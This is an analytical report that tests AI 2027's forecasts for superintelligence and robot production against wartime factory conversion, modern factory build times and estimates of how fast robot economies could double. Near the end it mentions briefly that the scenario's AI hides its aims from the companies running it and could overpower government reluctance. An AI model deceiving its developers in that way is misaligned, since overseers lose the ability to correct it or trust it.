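AI 2027 warns that its forecast is much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it. During 2027, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job in the scenario to surpassing people at every task, though AI 2027 considers it plausible that this could happen up to about five times faster or slower. At the slow end, superintelligence would arrive around the end of 2031. A note added on 22 November 2025 says that 2027 had been the mode of its authors' forecasts for AGI, not the median.

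Since then the AI 2027 team has revised its AI forecasts several times. In January 2026 the team's median dates for AGI were several years later than in the scenario, but then they began to move earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo 2026) reported in April that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. An AI counts as an automated coder when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Both forecasters' medians for AI that can match the best human specialists in almost every kind of mental work also moved about a year and a half earlier.

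One reason they gave for the change was that the length of coding task that AI can complete was growing faster than they had thought. They had estimated that it doubled every five and a half months, and now Kokotajlo estimated four months and Lifland four and a half. The abilities of a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, also led Kokotajlo to lower his threshold for full coding automation. He had thought that AI would need to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person three years, and he reduced this to one year.

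Another reason was Lifland's finding, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), that measurable progress had gone at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, were 74.5% in mid-2025, below the predicted 85%. If progress continued at the same rate, superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029. Lifland also expected computing power and the number of researchers to grow more slowly in future, which would move the date to mid-2030.

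None of these revisions gives a new date for robots, but a rough one follows if the gap between superintelligence and a million robots a month stays at one year, as in the race ending. Except for the first row, the right-hand column of the table is this report's own calculation from that assumption. In the last two rows, the date of superintelligence is each forecaster's April median for the automated coder plus his median time from full coding automation to superintelligence. Lifland gave those times in February as about one year for Kokotajlo and about two for himself.

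| Basis | Superintelligence | A million robots a month |
|---|---|---|
| Race ending, as published | around December 2027 | end of 2028 |
| AI continues at 65% of the scenario's pace | mid-2029 | mid-2030 |
| The same, with slower growth in computing power and staff | mid-2030 | mid-2031 |
| Kokotajlo's medians | mid-2029 | mid-2030 |
| Lifland's medians | mid-2032 | mid-2033 |

The last two rows are probably a little early, because adding up medians makes too little allowance for stages that overrun badly.

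In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, which added two more ways to estimate when AI will automate coding, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. The next update, dated November 2026, is titled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. If superintelligence did come by the end of 2027, the one-year gap would again put production of a million robots a month at the end of 2028.

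There is no strong reason to expect the gap to stay at one year. It could be shorter if superintelligence comes later, because ordinary companies will have had more time to build robots, robot factories and stores of training data, leaving less for AI to do. AI 2027's slowdown ending already assumes that Tesla and other companies have produced large fleets of robots by 2027. The gap could also be much longer. Lifland's 65% comes from measures such as coding scores, revenue and computing power, which can't show how quickly anyone could convert a car factory.

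## How fast did factories convert to war production in the 1940s?

American output of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year during the Second World War, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report from the research group Epoch AI. At that rate, output doubles about every eight months. Individual factories could take much longer to get going. Ford's Willow Run bomber plant took about twenty months from first plan to first flight, and almost two more years to reach full production.

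The speed of wartime conversion matters to AI 2027's dates because nearly all of the scenario's first million robots a month would have to come from factories that people had already built.

### What the scenarios take from the war

*AI 2027* compares its robot buildup to wartime mobilisation, when countries converted car plants to make planes and tanks, redirected raw materials from consumer goods to weapons, and reorganised transport to match. In the scenario, superintelligent AIs do the same to produce robots, which they design to be better than today's and cheaper to make. Those robots then help to build newer factories, and from that point the wartime comparison is of little use. The scenario also has AI carry out the conversion about five times faster than people did, a separate assumption that evidence from the 1940s can't confirm or refute.

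Aschenbrenner writes about mobilising American industry too, but mostly to build chips, datacentres and power plants. Situational Awareness' *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* opens with Niels Bohr's remark to Edward Teller in 1944 that the Manhattan Project had meant "turning the whole country into a factory". If the trend Aschenbrenner extends continues, the largest computing cluster in about 2030 would cost more than $1 trillion and need over a fifth of current US electricity production. He thinks natural gas could power it. Forty rigs could drill the roughly 1,200 new wells needed in less than a year, and the power plants would cost around $100 billion, though the more efficient kind takes about two years to build.

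Situational Awareness uses the Second World War mainly to show how much a country can spend and how suddenly it can act. The United States borrowed over 60% of its GDP during the war, which would be more than $17 trillion today. The $1 trillion a year that the essay expects the world to invest in AI by 2027 is about 3% of American GDP. Chapter *IV. The Project* predicts that the government will seem inactive and then act all at once, as it did in the war and during Covid. For robot factories, however, chapter *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* compares the change in growth to the Industrial Revolution. Data on wartime factories can therefore test AI 2027's dates much better than those in Situational Awareness.

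### Willow Run

In January 1941, Henry Ford and his manufacturing chief, Charles Sorensen, visited Consolidated Aircraft in California, which was already making the B-24 Liberator, a four-engine bomber. They thought its methods were 35 years behind the car industry's, according to Don Sherman in the Belleville-Area Independent, a local newspaper. The goal at the time was one bomber a day. Sorensen worked overnight and forecast that a $200 million factory with 100,000 workers could finish one an hour.

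In March 1941 the government gave Ford a contract, and 300 men began clearing a wood at Willow Run, near Ypsilanti in Michigan. According to Mac's Motor City Garage's *Video Inside the Ford Willow Run Bomber Plant*, builders broke ground in April on bare farmland for a factory with 3.5 million square feet of floor space. *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, an online exhibit from the museum The Henry Ford, dates the first production in parts of the plant to September, five months later. The dedication ceremony took place on 22 October.

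The first complete bomber took much longer. Mac's Motor City Garage reports that it flew in September 1942, seventeen months after the ground-breaking. The Washtenaw Voice's *Ypsilanti's oldest claim to fame* says the first B-24 left the assembly line within fourteen months, which would be June. The two dates may refer to different stages of completion. By either date, Ford took longer to get from the first parts to a whole aircraft than it had taken to build the factory and start some of the machines.

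The design caused much of the trouble. Engineers spent four months producing five miles of blueprints a day, the Washtenaw Voice reports, and the Army changed the aircraft eight times between September 1940 and December 1941, while Ford was planning the parts and the building. Later changes delayed production and sometimes stopped it. The Henry Ford's *B-24 Bomber Wing Assembly, Ford Motor Company Willow Run Plant, 1944* points out that planes were much more complex than cars and needed constant changes, which are hard to make on a standardised assembly line. Each station repeats one operation, often with tools that fit only one version of a part, so even a small change to a wing can make expensive equipment useless.

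Ford also needed workers. The plant employed more than 42,000 people at its peak, and about a third of those on the assembly line were women. The company, the federal government and several city officials had assumed that workers would commute rather than move nearby, but a new town, Willow Run Village, was eventually built to help house them.

Output stayed low for so long that critics called Willow Run "Willit Run?". The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant* describes a visit from Harry Truman, who then led a committee on waste in war production. Edsel Ford, the company's president, and his team explained the problems with design changes, but Truman wanted finished bombers rather than excuses.

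Willow Run reached one bomber an hour around the middle of 1944. The Washtenaw Voice puts this two years after the first aircraft, and a local history from Ann Arbor District Library gives a similar date. At its best the plant averaged one every 63 minutes, and Mac's Motor City Garage reports that the line once reached one every 55. According to The Henry Ford's *Henry Ford at Willow Run Bomber Plant Construction Site, 1941*, the plant was making 650 a month by the end of 1944 and made 8,685 in total before closing in 1945. At one an hour, it could make 650 a month only by running day and night, so that figure may be closer to its capacity than to its actual output.

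The plant reached the production rate Sorensen had predicted, with about half the workers he had forecast. But getting there took nearly three and a half years from his night in the hotel, and the plant closed the following year.

Willow Run is also an awkward example for AI 2027, because Ford built the factory from scratch to make its best-known wartime product, the B-24 bomber, rather than converting a car plant. Ford brought its managers, its engineers and its way of organising work from the car business. Every American car company did turn its existing workforce and facilities to military production, as The Henry Ford's *B-24 Bomber in Flight, Willow Run Bomber Plant, 1944* notes, and Ford made no civilian vehicles between 1942 and 1945.

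If robots are about as complicated as cars, a car plant could probably switch to making them with less new equipment than Ford needed for the B-24 bomber. Willow Run would then be too pessimistic a guide to production of the first robots, but it would still show that mass production can begin some time after a factory opens.

### How fast national output grew

A single factory's growth rate depends heavily on the start date chosen. If Willow Run finished one bomber in September 1942 and 650 in December 1944, its monthly output doubled about every three months over that period, but it had produced nothing in the twenty months before September 1942. National figures are more useful because they combine factories at different stages.

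Denain and Rivière looked at how quickly output grew before and after a demand shock, a sudden rise in demand that makes manufacturers expand as fast as they can. They express growth as a yearly multiplier, from which we calculated the last three columns of the table. For American fighters, the multiplier of 2.8 gives a doubling time of 12 × ln 2 / ln 2.8, or about 8 months.

| Product | Multiplier before | Multiplier after | Doubling time before | Doubling time after | After ÷ before |
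|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes (Second World War) | 1.25 | 2.8 | 37 months | 8 months | 2.2 |
| US tanks (Second World War) | 2.57 | 4.47 | 9 months | 5.5 months | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks (Second World War) | 1.32 | 1.91 | 30 months | 13 months | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber (Second World War) | about 1.0 | 4.65 | no growth | 5.4 months | 4.7 |
| FPV drones, worldwide (Ukraine war) | 1.11 | 1.32 | 80 months | 30 months | 1.2 |
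| US and EU artillery shells (Ukraine war) | about 1.0 | 1.7 | no growth | 16 months | 1.7 |

Synthetic rubber production grew fastest, but the industry started from almost nothing. Multiplying output by 4.65 each year for four years raises it nearly 470-fold, which is much easier when the first year's output is tiny. Denain and Rivière point out that even with urgent demand and enormous government spending, the industry took four years to build. Output can therefore double quickly and still take years to reach useful quantities.

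In AI 2027's slowdown ending, robot output rises tenfold in about five months, between February and July 2028, which is much faster than anything in the table. A tenfold rise would take about 18 months at the wartime growth rates for rubber or American tanks, 27 months at the rate for fighters and 43 months at the rate for Soviet tanks. The wartime record supports the idea that a determined country can multiply its output of a complicated machine tenfold in a few years, but whether it could do so in a few months depends entirely on how much faster AI could do the work.

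Denain and Rivière instead use the ratio in the last column, and conclude that a demand shock speeds up growth by a factor of roughly 1.4 to 2.2. This range covers four of the six rows, leaving out rubber at the top and drones at the bottom. Applied to robots, this speedup would give doubling times of five to eight months for four-legged robots and ten to sixteen months for robotic arms, wheeled robots and drones. Denain and Rivière combine these rates with limits on factories and parts to project output for 2030, assuming that ordinary human engineers and managers are in charge.

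With this method, the answer depends a lot on how fast robots were multiplying before the shock. American tanks and modern artillery shells have almost the same ratio, but tank output doubled every five and a half months and shell output every sixteen, because tank production was already growing quickly. Nobody knows whether a sudden demand for robots would multiply their existing growth rate or push production towards a new rate that doesn't depend on the old one, and the table can't distinguish between the two.

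In the Ukraine war, by contrast, the countries supplying weapons did not convert their whole economies to war production. Artillery shells are old, simple products with known designs, and the United States and the EU had a pressing reason to make more, but their output grew by a factor of only 1.7 a year, more slowly than that of any wartime product in the table. Worldwide output of FPV drones, which a pilot steers through a live video feed, grew more slowly still, though this probably understates growth in the war itself because it includes drones made for other uses. FPV production began in artisan workshops rather than large factories and later passed two million drones a year. Since AI 2027 counts drones as robots, its robot totals could rise quickly in the same way without adding many machines that can build factories.

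### One product or a whole economy

All of these growth rates are for single products, and an existing economy supplied everything else. American factories could make more fighters without the country's mines, railways and power stations growing at the same rate, because they could use materials and workers diverted from other uses.

Suppose aircraft production uses 5% of a country's aluminium. If the government diverts the metal from other industries, aircraft output can double four times, reaching 80% of the supply, without any new smelters. At one doubling every eight months, this allows almost three years of very fast growth. A fifth doubling would require more aluminium. A self-contained robot economy has no outside industries to take aluminium from, so each doubling of the whole economy requires twice as many smelters, mines and power plants, unless it uses them more efficiently.

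AI 2027 partly allows for this, and the wartime comparison is reasonable for the stage when its zones can still buy from the human economy. But the comparison doesn't directly support the claim that a truly autonomous robot economy would double in about a year, because no country in the 1940s doubled its total output as fast as its tank output. The robot economy would also need more doublings. Tank output that grew 4.47-fold a year for three years would end up 89 times as high, whereas the robot economy would have to grow about 760-fold after 2028 to cover 1% of the Earth's surface, on the rough estimate in the previous section.

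Wartime governments also had powers that companies lack. They could ration materials among factories and stop production that didn't help the war. Ford's *We Played a Major Role in the "Arsenal of Democracy"* describes a complete shutdown of the company's civilian vehicle production. In AI 2027, governments waive regulations in the zones, but nobody orders people to stop buying cars. OpenBrain could offer carmakers enough money to give up their usual business, and for the car plants themselves this might work almost as well as an order to stop civilian production. It is harder to see how this would work for thousands of suppliers with other customers, unless the zones bought many of them too.

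Another difference is that wartime factories mostly made things that somebody already knew how to make. Ford could visit a working B-24 factory before it designed its own, and it still struggled for years. AI 2027's factories would make robots of a new design, then use them to build factories for more advanced ones. Every improvement would require design changes, which slowed production at Willow Run. AI might avoid some of that trouble by testing designs thoroughly in simulation or by making factories that are easier to adapt. The factories could also keep one design for a while, but that would slow improvement, and the scenario needs both rapid improvement and rapid mass production.

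### Could demand for robots be stronger than wartime demand?

Denain and Rivière argue that robot production might grow faster than wartime rates suggest. Billions of people do physical work, so a robot that could replace a worker at a fraction of the cost would have an almost unlimited market. This could be a far larger economic shock than any in their table, and it would help manufacturers raise more money and give them stronger reasons to fix shortages quickly. But wartime governments had the power to redirect whole industries, which Denain and Rivière count as a reason robot production might grow more slowly. They leave open whether it would be faster or slower overall than in the historical cases.

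Stronger demand would help most with investments that take time to pay off. A supplier that expected to sell robot parts for decades would have more reason to build a large new plant than one that expected the war to end. Wartime production grew for several years and then fell sharply when the orders stopped, so we can infer little from its peak about how far it could have grown. If robots kept earning more than they cost, companies would have no similar reason to stop expanding.

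It is less clear that more demand would shorten the early delays. The government wanted Willow Run's bombers badly enough to send Truman to ask about the delays, but Ford still couldn't make them quickly until it had usable drawings, working equipment and enough trained people. More money might have bought additional factories at the same time, or better housing for the workers, but it would not have stopped the Army from changing the design.

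## Could superintelligence make that conversion five times faster?

*AI 2027* assumes that superintelligent AI converts factories about five times faster than people did in the 1940s. The figure appears only in a note, where Kokotajlo and Lifland call it "a reasonable guess" for a million superintelligences directing the work. They say it takes bottlenecks into account and that they are very uncertain about it, but they don't show how they got it. A speed-up of about three times is easier to defend, because some of the time goes on physical steps that better management can't shorten much.

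### Where the figure comes from

A fivefold speedup roughly fits the scenario's dates. In the race ending, the special economic zones start around the middle of 2028 and make a million robots a month by the end of the year. Ford took about 39 months to go from contract to full production at Willow Run, and a fifth of that is about eight months. In the slowdown ending, robot output rises tenfold in about five months. At its wartime growth rate, American fighter production took about 27 months to rise tenfold, and a fifth of that is a little over five months.

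Scott Alexander gives a fuller argument in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025), though he says the views in it are his own. He thinks Willow Run moved quickly because it had almost unlimited money and government support, talented people in charge, and the use of Ford's existing capacity to build and staff factories. He argues that superintelligence would have all of these. It would supply the talent itself, and investors would be eager to fund it. Governments would support it because a rival country might otherwise pull ahead. If full automation meant growth of 50% a year and half-hearted automation 25%, he writes, a delay of more than a year or so would be "slow-motion national suicide". At those rates, if two economies started out equal, the faster one would be 20% larger after one year and about two and a half times as large after five.

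An AI company could buy the factories it needs. Alexander points out that in 2025 OpenAI was already worth more than all the American car companies except Tesla combined, and says it could buy Ford "tomorrow". According to *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, a summary of his 80,000 Hours podcast interview, Kokotajlo imagines converting all car factories to make robots, since cars and robots have similar components, and expects a robot economy within months.

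To go five times faster than wartime conversion, AI needs some advantage that Ford and the government lacked, and the only one on Alexander's list is talent. Money, political support and existing factories help to explain why wartime conversion was as fast as it was, so having them again would let AI match that pace. Buying a carmaker would give AI buildings, a workforce and the right to stop making cars, but Ford already had all three in 1941 and still needed more than three years.

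Alexander says the scenario's claim is that superintelligence could do in one year what 1940s bureaucrats did in three, and he is himself sceptical even of that threefold speedup. He may be counting from the arrival of superintelligence, which comes about a year before production reaches a million robots a month in the race ending. Despite his doubts, he defers to Kokotajlo and the other forecasters because they have studied the question and he has only "vague heuristics" to set against their work.

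The pace that AI is supposed to multiply is also uncertain. In a January 2025 comment on *How quickly could robots scale up*, an article by 80,000 Hours co-founder Benjamin Todd, Kokotajlo considered wartime production of combat aircraft. After a brief look at the data, he thought it had risen tenfold in one to two years and then slowed to about a doubling each year. He guessed that a world run by humans, but convinced that humanoid robots would win a war, might multiply its robot production by about ten a year, much faster than the 2.8-fold a year that Denain and Rivière found for American fighters. With a multiplier of five, production would rise tenfold every two and a half months at Kokotajlo's pace, but would take more than five months at the fighter rate. The choice of wartime baseline alone therefore changes the result by about a factor of two.

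Some estimates of what conversion could produce are far higher than the scenario's. Todd estimates in a forum article, *Once robots can do physical jobs*, that converted car factories might be making a billion robots a year in under five years, about 80 times the scenario's million a month.

### What AI would do faster

The largest saving would probably come from design and planning. The copies of Agent-5, the superintelligence in the race ending, think at about 200 times human speed, so Kokotajlo and Lifland calculate that each copy does a century of thinking in six months. Ford's engineers spent four months drawing the blueprints for the B-24, work that would take about fifteen hours at 200 times the speed. Simulation might also have spared Ford many of the later design changes.

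A new robot design with fewer parts saves time at every later step, but a more advanced one may need machines that nobody makes yet. AI 2027 expects robots that are both cheaper and more advanced, so its first factories might save time on some steps and lose it on others.

Instructions shown on phones or augmented-reality glasses, which display information over what the wearer sees, would let a newcomer fit a cable or bolt down a machine without first learning the trade, and AI could catch mistakes as they happened. This would have helped at Willow Run, which had to find and train tens of thousands of people. People disagree about whether instructions can replace skills that can't be put into words.

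Central planning would reduce waiting. If one AI tracks the stock and schedule of every site, it can order equipment before a building is ready, or move a crew to another job when a delivery is late. Wartime governments tried something similar by rationing materials, with far less information. But even a perfect schedule has to include the time a supplier takes to build a large press or machine tool.

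Waiving regulation could save many months on a new factory in a country with slow permits. It would save less time on the conversions, which come first. A car plant already stands on an industrial site, so converting it takes fewer approvals, and it probably lies outside any zone set up in an empty desert to waive the rules. Alexander expects AI to start with existing factories, perhaps in Detroit, whose workers live in an ordinary city. He suggests small zones covering a few blocks. Where governments don't waive the rules, the scenario includes delays. In its race ending, new medicines get through the American drug regulator faster than ever, but still "excruciatingly" slowly.

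Unlimited capital lets AI build many factories at once, pay for night shifts and order spare machines in case some arrive late. This raises total output more than it shortens the time needed to build any one factory.

### Forethought's tenfold gain from human workers

Forethought has made the most explicit estimate of what AI could achieve before robots take over physical work. It calls this stage AI-directed human labour, in which people do the work on detailed instructions from AI. In a research note it describes as rough, Forethought multiplies three gains to estimate that this stage could raise physical output about tenfold.

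First, each worker might produce twice as much if they carried cameras and microphones so that AI could watch their work and advise them as they did it. Studies within firms have found that the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, and American labourers earn between $13 and $26 an hour. To double average output, AI would have to bring nearly everyone up to the level of the best workers, and Forethought thinks it might take them beyond that. But some of the difference between workers comes from strength, dexterity and practice, which advice can't supply. The wage gap is even weaker evidence, because people also earn more for working in expensive cities or dangerous jobs.

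Better organisation might then triple output, since the top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. AI management would probably help most here. It could improve the processes of whole factories and coordinate large projects by following everyone's work and adjusting the plan. However, the best firms often have better machines too, and AI can't replace other firms' machines just by giving advice. The best firms may also have better workers, an advantage Forethought has already counted in the first gain.

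The last gain is another doubling, as people whose office work AI has taken over move into manual jobs. Doubling the number of manual workers would require as many people to switch as already do manual work. In AI 2027, very high pay draws them in, but many might prefer to live on benefits or savings, and some couldn't do heavy work.

Together these make 2 × 3 × 2 = 12, which Forethought rounds down to about 10. The product assumes that output rises in proportion to labour, even though the number of machines stays the same. In the production function from the first section, Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3, doubling both the quality and the number of workers quadruples L, but this multiplies output by only 4^0.7, or about 2.6. If better organisation also triples A, output rises about eightfold. If it only doubles A, because of the overlaps above, output rises about fivefold.

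Forethought doesn't say how long a fivefold rise in physical output would take. It thinks AI direction could in principle spread quite quickly, because that needs no advances in robotics, but that regulation and people's ability to adapt would set the pace in practice. The gain would also come only once, because humans can work only so efficiently and further growth would need robots.

Raising output doesn't necessarily speed up conversion by the same factor. If AI made each installer twice as productive and organised the installers three times as well, they might fit out a factory six times faster, provided that only their work held things up. Forethought doesn't expect the full benefit when factories have to be built. In estimating how quickly robots could multiply, it assumes that control by superhuman AI would shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four. This range is for factories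 and robots already in operation, so it isn't a direct estimate of conversion speed, but it is the closest figure Forethought gives, and it is below five.

### How much delay a fivefold speed-up allows

If AI can shorten only some of the steps in a process, the other steps limit the total gain. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who applied it in 1967 to computers that split a task among many processors. Let f be the share of the original time that nothing can shorten, and k the factor by which AI speeds up the rest. The overall speed-up is

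S = 1 / (f + (1 − f) / k)

Suppose AI can do 80% of the work ten times faster but can't speed up the other 20%. A process that took 100 weeks would then take 20 + 8 = 28 weeks, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did the 80% instantly, the process would still take 20 weeks, which is only five times faster. A fivefold speed-up therefore requires the work AI can't speed up to take less than a fifth of the original time, or exactly a fifth if the rest becomes instant.

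| Share of time that can't be shortened | Rest done 5 times faster | Rest done 10 times faster | Rest done 100 times faster | Rest done instantly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.2 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 10% | 3.6 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 40% | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Willow Run took 39 months to reach full production, and about five of those passed between breaking ground and making the first parts. If AI could not have shortened those five months but had done everything else ten times faster, the plant would have reached full production in 8.4 months, or 4.6 times faster. If another five months had gone on steps that AI couldn't shorten either, such as test flights, moving workers to the area and waiting for machine tools, the total would have been 12.9 months, or three times faster. The second five months is a guess, but it shows how a few months of ordinary delays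 could keep the speedup well below five times.

Kokotajlo and Lifland accept this kind of reasoning elsewhere. When OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of an AI called Agent-3, each thinking at thirty times human speed, they estimate that its algorithms improve only about four times faster, after accounting for the time experiments take. Since better algorithms account for only about half of AI progress, overall progress only doubles in speed. Agent-5 is far more capable than Agent-3, so its multiplier could be higher. But converting factories involves far more physical work than software research, so a fivefold speedup is ambitious by the scenario's own standards.

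The law describes a fixed series of steps, and AI could avoid some of its limits by changing the series. It could do some steps at the same time, or choose robots that need little special equipment. Denain and Rivière expect factory building to delay drones and wheeled robots much less than humanoids. If the first million robots a month were mostly simple machines, the multiplier could exceed five, though those machines would add less to the growth of the robot economy.

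### How long factories take now

The scenario compares its conversion with the 1940s, but a factory owner in 2028 would start from modern methods. Denain and Rivière collected recent building times for their estimate of robot production. Ordinary human engineers and managers achieved all the times in the table except the last two, which come from the scenario.

| Project | Time | What the time covers |
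|---|---|---|
| Tesla's Shanghai factory | 8 months | ground-breaking to trial production of cars |
| New factory in China, usual | 10–12 months | start of building to first production |
| New factory in China, at the fastest | 6–9 months | the same |
| Refit of an American car plant | 6–10 months | complete change of the assembly line |
| New factory in most Western countries | 2 years or more | start of building to first production |
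| AI 2027, race ending | about 6 months | start of the zones to a million robots a month |
| AI 2027, slowdown ending | about 3 months | announcement of the zones to their operation |

Ford's plant in Louisville, one of the American refits, has about 3 million square feet of floor space and took eight to ten months to convert from petrol cars to electric ones.

These times make the scenario look less extreme in one way. If AI only matched the fastest refits, an American car plant could start making robots within about half a year of a decision to convert it. The slowdown ending needs AI to work two to three times faster than today's managers, which is much less than five times. New Western factories would need a larger improvement. Building them at the best Chinese pace would be roughly three times faster than now, but permits explain only part of that gap, since Chinese builders also have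 suppliers and experienced crews nearby.

Much of the remaining difficulty comes after the first machine leaves the line. Denain and Rivière say that putting up the building is often the easier part. The owner also has to install precision equipment, check that it works within its tolerances, develop the production process and get workers who can run it. When Tesla Shanghai began trial production, it could make some cars, but the factories in AI 2027 have to reach high output in the same few months. Suppose AI cut an eight-month refit to four months. In the scenario's race ending, that would leave two months to go from the first robot to full production. That stage took 21 months at Willow Run, so AI would have to do it about ten times faster.

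Agility Robotics' factory in the United States, RoboFab, makes between 150 and 500 humanoids a year, far short of its target of 10,000. Low demand could explain most of that gap, as there is little useful work for humanoids yet, so it isn't clear how fast the factory could expand if customers wanted more.

The number of workers is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, some 40,000 construction workers and 40,000 to 120,000 people to run the lines. Making a million a month would take about a fifth more of each. A country where AI had just taken over much of the office work could find enough workers. But all the factories would order machine tools and hire experienced installers at the same time, and parts shortages could hold up a finished factory.

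Denain and Rivière's projection gives another way to estimate the multiplier. If demand rose hugely at the end of 2027 and people managed the response, they think the world could plausibly be making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. In AI 2027, production reaches a million robots a month, or 12 million a year, at the end of 2028. If all those robots were humanoids, AI would have to achieve in one year slightly more than people might in three, which again suggests a multiplier of a little over three. The scenario includes many simpler machines, so the multiplier could be lower.

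### Would institutions hold it back for longer?

Some sceptics expect the change to take decades. If they are right, it matters little whether the speed-up is three times or five times. The best-known statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AI forecasting, cites them and the economic historian Paul David for the observation that general-purpose technologies have taken decades to transform economies. Electricity, for example, produced no measurable gain in productivity for decades after its introduction. Many factory owners at first replaced their steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts. They gained much more when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the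 building around the flow of work, but that required redesigning the whole factory.

*AI and the Economy* (2026) similarly argues that firms today often need years or even decades to reorganise production around a new technology. It concludes, more hopefully, that AI's eventual effect may be larger than current productivity figures suggest. The history of electricity supports both claims, since the gains came late and were large.

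Alexander replies that the order of events would be different this time. He agrees that slow factory building and regulation could stretch the change over decades if AI improved gradually and spread as it improved. In AI 2027, software research produces superintelligence within about a year, before most of the economy has changed. The question then is what "full superintelligences" could do in an otherwise normal world. Superintelligent AI could tell factory owners how to rearrange their buildings, which electric motors couldn't do. Aschenbrenner, whom the same review cites, similarly argues that advanced AI could adapt to each organisation and learn on the job, so firms would have less to reorganise.

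The zones also weaken the historical argument. Electricity spread slowly partly because thousands of owners had to decide separately to invest in it, whereas a single AI planner with its own factories doesn't need anyone else to adopt anything. Wartime conversion didn't take decades either. So the argument is much stronger against rapid growth of the whole economy than against rapid conversion of a few dozen factories. It still applies somewhat to those factories, because someone has to find out by trial which new arrangement of a factory works. Superintelligence would reduce the number of trials, but nobody knows by how much. Those who expect rapid change say that today's productivity figures can't settle this, since no AI can yet remove the obstacles to its own use. They may be right, but for the same reason there is no direct evidence for the fivefold figure.

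Economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues raised a different objection in 2024, according to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025). They argued that slow innovation in one sector can hold back every sector that depends on it, creating further bottlenecks. A robot factory might be ready in three months but not connected to the electricity grid for another year. AI 2027 answers that its AIs plan the whole supply chain together and expand supplies before anyone needs them. This is a good answer for shortages that the AIs can foresee and have time to fix. In the first six months they have hardly any time, so the zones have to rely on what human suppliers can already deliver.

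*The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023) divides bottlenecks into supply, regulation, technology and knowledge, and suggests that AI itself could ease many of them. It could probably help most with missing knowledge. But governments would have to agree to remove regulation, and the paper allows that humanity might deliberately choose slower growth. Alexander expects competition with China to overcome such reluctance, and thinks superintelligence would be persuasive enough to get its way anyway. Erdil and Besiroglu leave open whether governments regulate a technology less strictly when it is more valuable. They also ask whether early failures to control AI might make companies hold back in their own interest. In the race ending, companies have no such reason to hold back, because the AI hides its aims.

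These objections affect the date much more if they rule out a rapid conversion than if they only reduce the multiplier. Suppose the zones start in mid-2028 and would take 39 months at Ford's pace.

| Multiplier | Time needed | A million robots a month |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 months | early 2029 |
| 3 | 13 months | summer 2029 |
| 2 | 20 months | early 2030 |
| 1 | 39 months | autumn 2031 |

Reducing the multiplier from five to three delays the robots by only about five months. Even with no speed-up, they arrive less than three years later than in the scenario, a smaller difference than the gap between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for superintelligence.

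## How quickly could robots and their factories reproduce themselves?

Once AI has converted all the factories it can get, the robot economy can grow only as fast as robots and factories can build more of themselves. Most estimates put the doubling time of a fully automated economy using existing technology at one to two years. Doubling in a few weeks or days would require machines that nobody has designed yet.

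### A factory's weight in cars

*AI 2027* suggests that a robot economy might reproduce itself in less than a year, because a modern car factory takes less than a year to produce its own weight in cars.

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate the weight of Tesla's Shanghai factory by comparing it with the Empire State Building, which has 2.77 million square feet of floor space and weighs 365,000 tons. At the same weight per square foot, the factory's 4.5 million square feet would weigh about 590,000 tons. A tall building needs stronger supports than a low one, so the factory is probably lighter than that, and they say only that it weighs well under a million tons. The factory makes 750,000 cars a year at about two tons each, or 1.5 million tons. At that rate, it would produce its estimated weight in cars in less than five months, or in eight months if it weighed a full million tons.

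The arithmetic is fine for a rough estimate, but a car plant can't build a copy of itself. Much of its weight is concrete and structural steel, which are cheap and easy to make, but its presses, machine tools and robots are harder to make, and it can't produce them. It also buys in steel, glass, chips and many finished parts. The 1.5 million tons of cars are therefore the output of a long chain of mines, steelworks, parts factories and power stations, and the comparison should include the weight of that chain. If the suppliers' share of the chain weighs five times as much as the car plant, the whole chain needs two to four years to produce its own weight.

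Forethought avoids some of these problems by comparing monetary values instead of weights. American manufacturers had about $5.4 trillion worth of buildings and equipment in 2022 and added $2.6 trillion of value (Forethought's note gives both figures in billions, apparently by mistake). Value added excludes what a factory pays its suppliers, so it doesn't count work done by mines and power stations. At that rate, manufacturers would need about two years to add as much value as their buildings and equipment are worth.

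Forethought's initial estimate ignores human labour, which makes up very roughly half the cost of producing buildings and equipment. But robots would probably cost less than people, and automated factories could run day and night. Forethought expects the longer hours to outweigh the missing labour costs. It also assumes that AI management would shorten the doubling time by a further factor of two to four, which brings its estimate down to a year or less. Without the assumption about AI management, the estimate would stay near two years, and it would still leave out the power stations and mines that have to grow along with the factories.

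### How soon a robot earns its own price

The shortest doubling times come from comparing a robot's price with human wages. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, imagines a robot that costs $30,000 and replaces labour worth $30 an hour. The robot would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks if it works around the clock.

If the owners spend everything the robots earn on more robots, the number of robots doubles in less than six weeks, because the new ones start earning as well. With a payback time P, the number of robots after a time t is

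N(t) = N(0) × e^(t/P)

and the doubling time is P × ln 2, or 0.693 × 6 = about four weeks. A thousand robots would become more than six million within a year.

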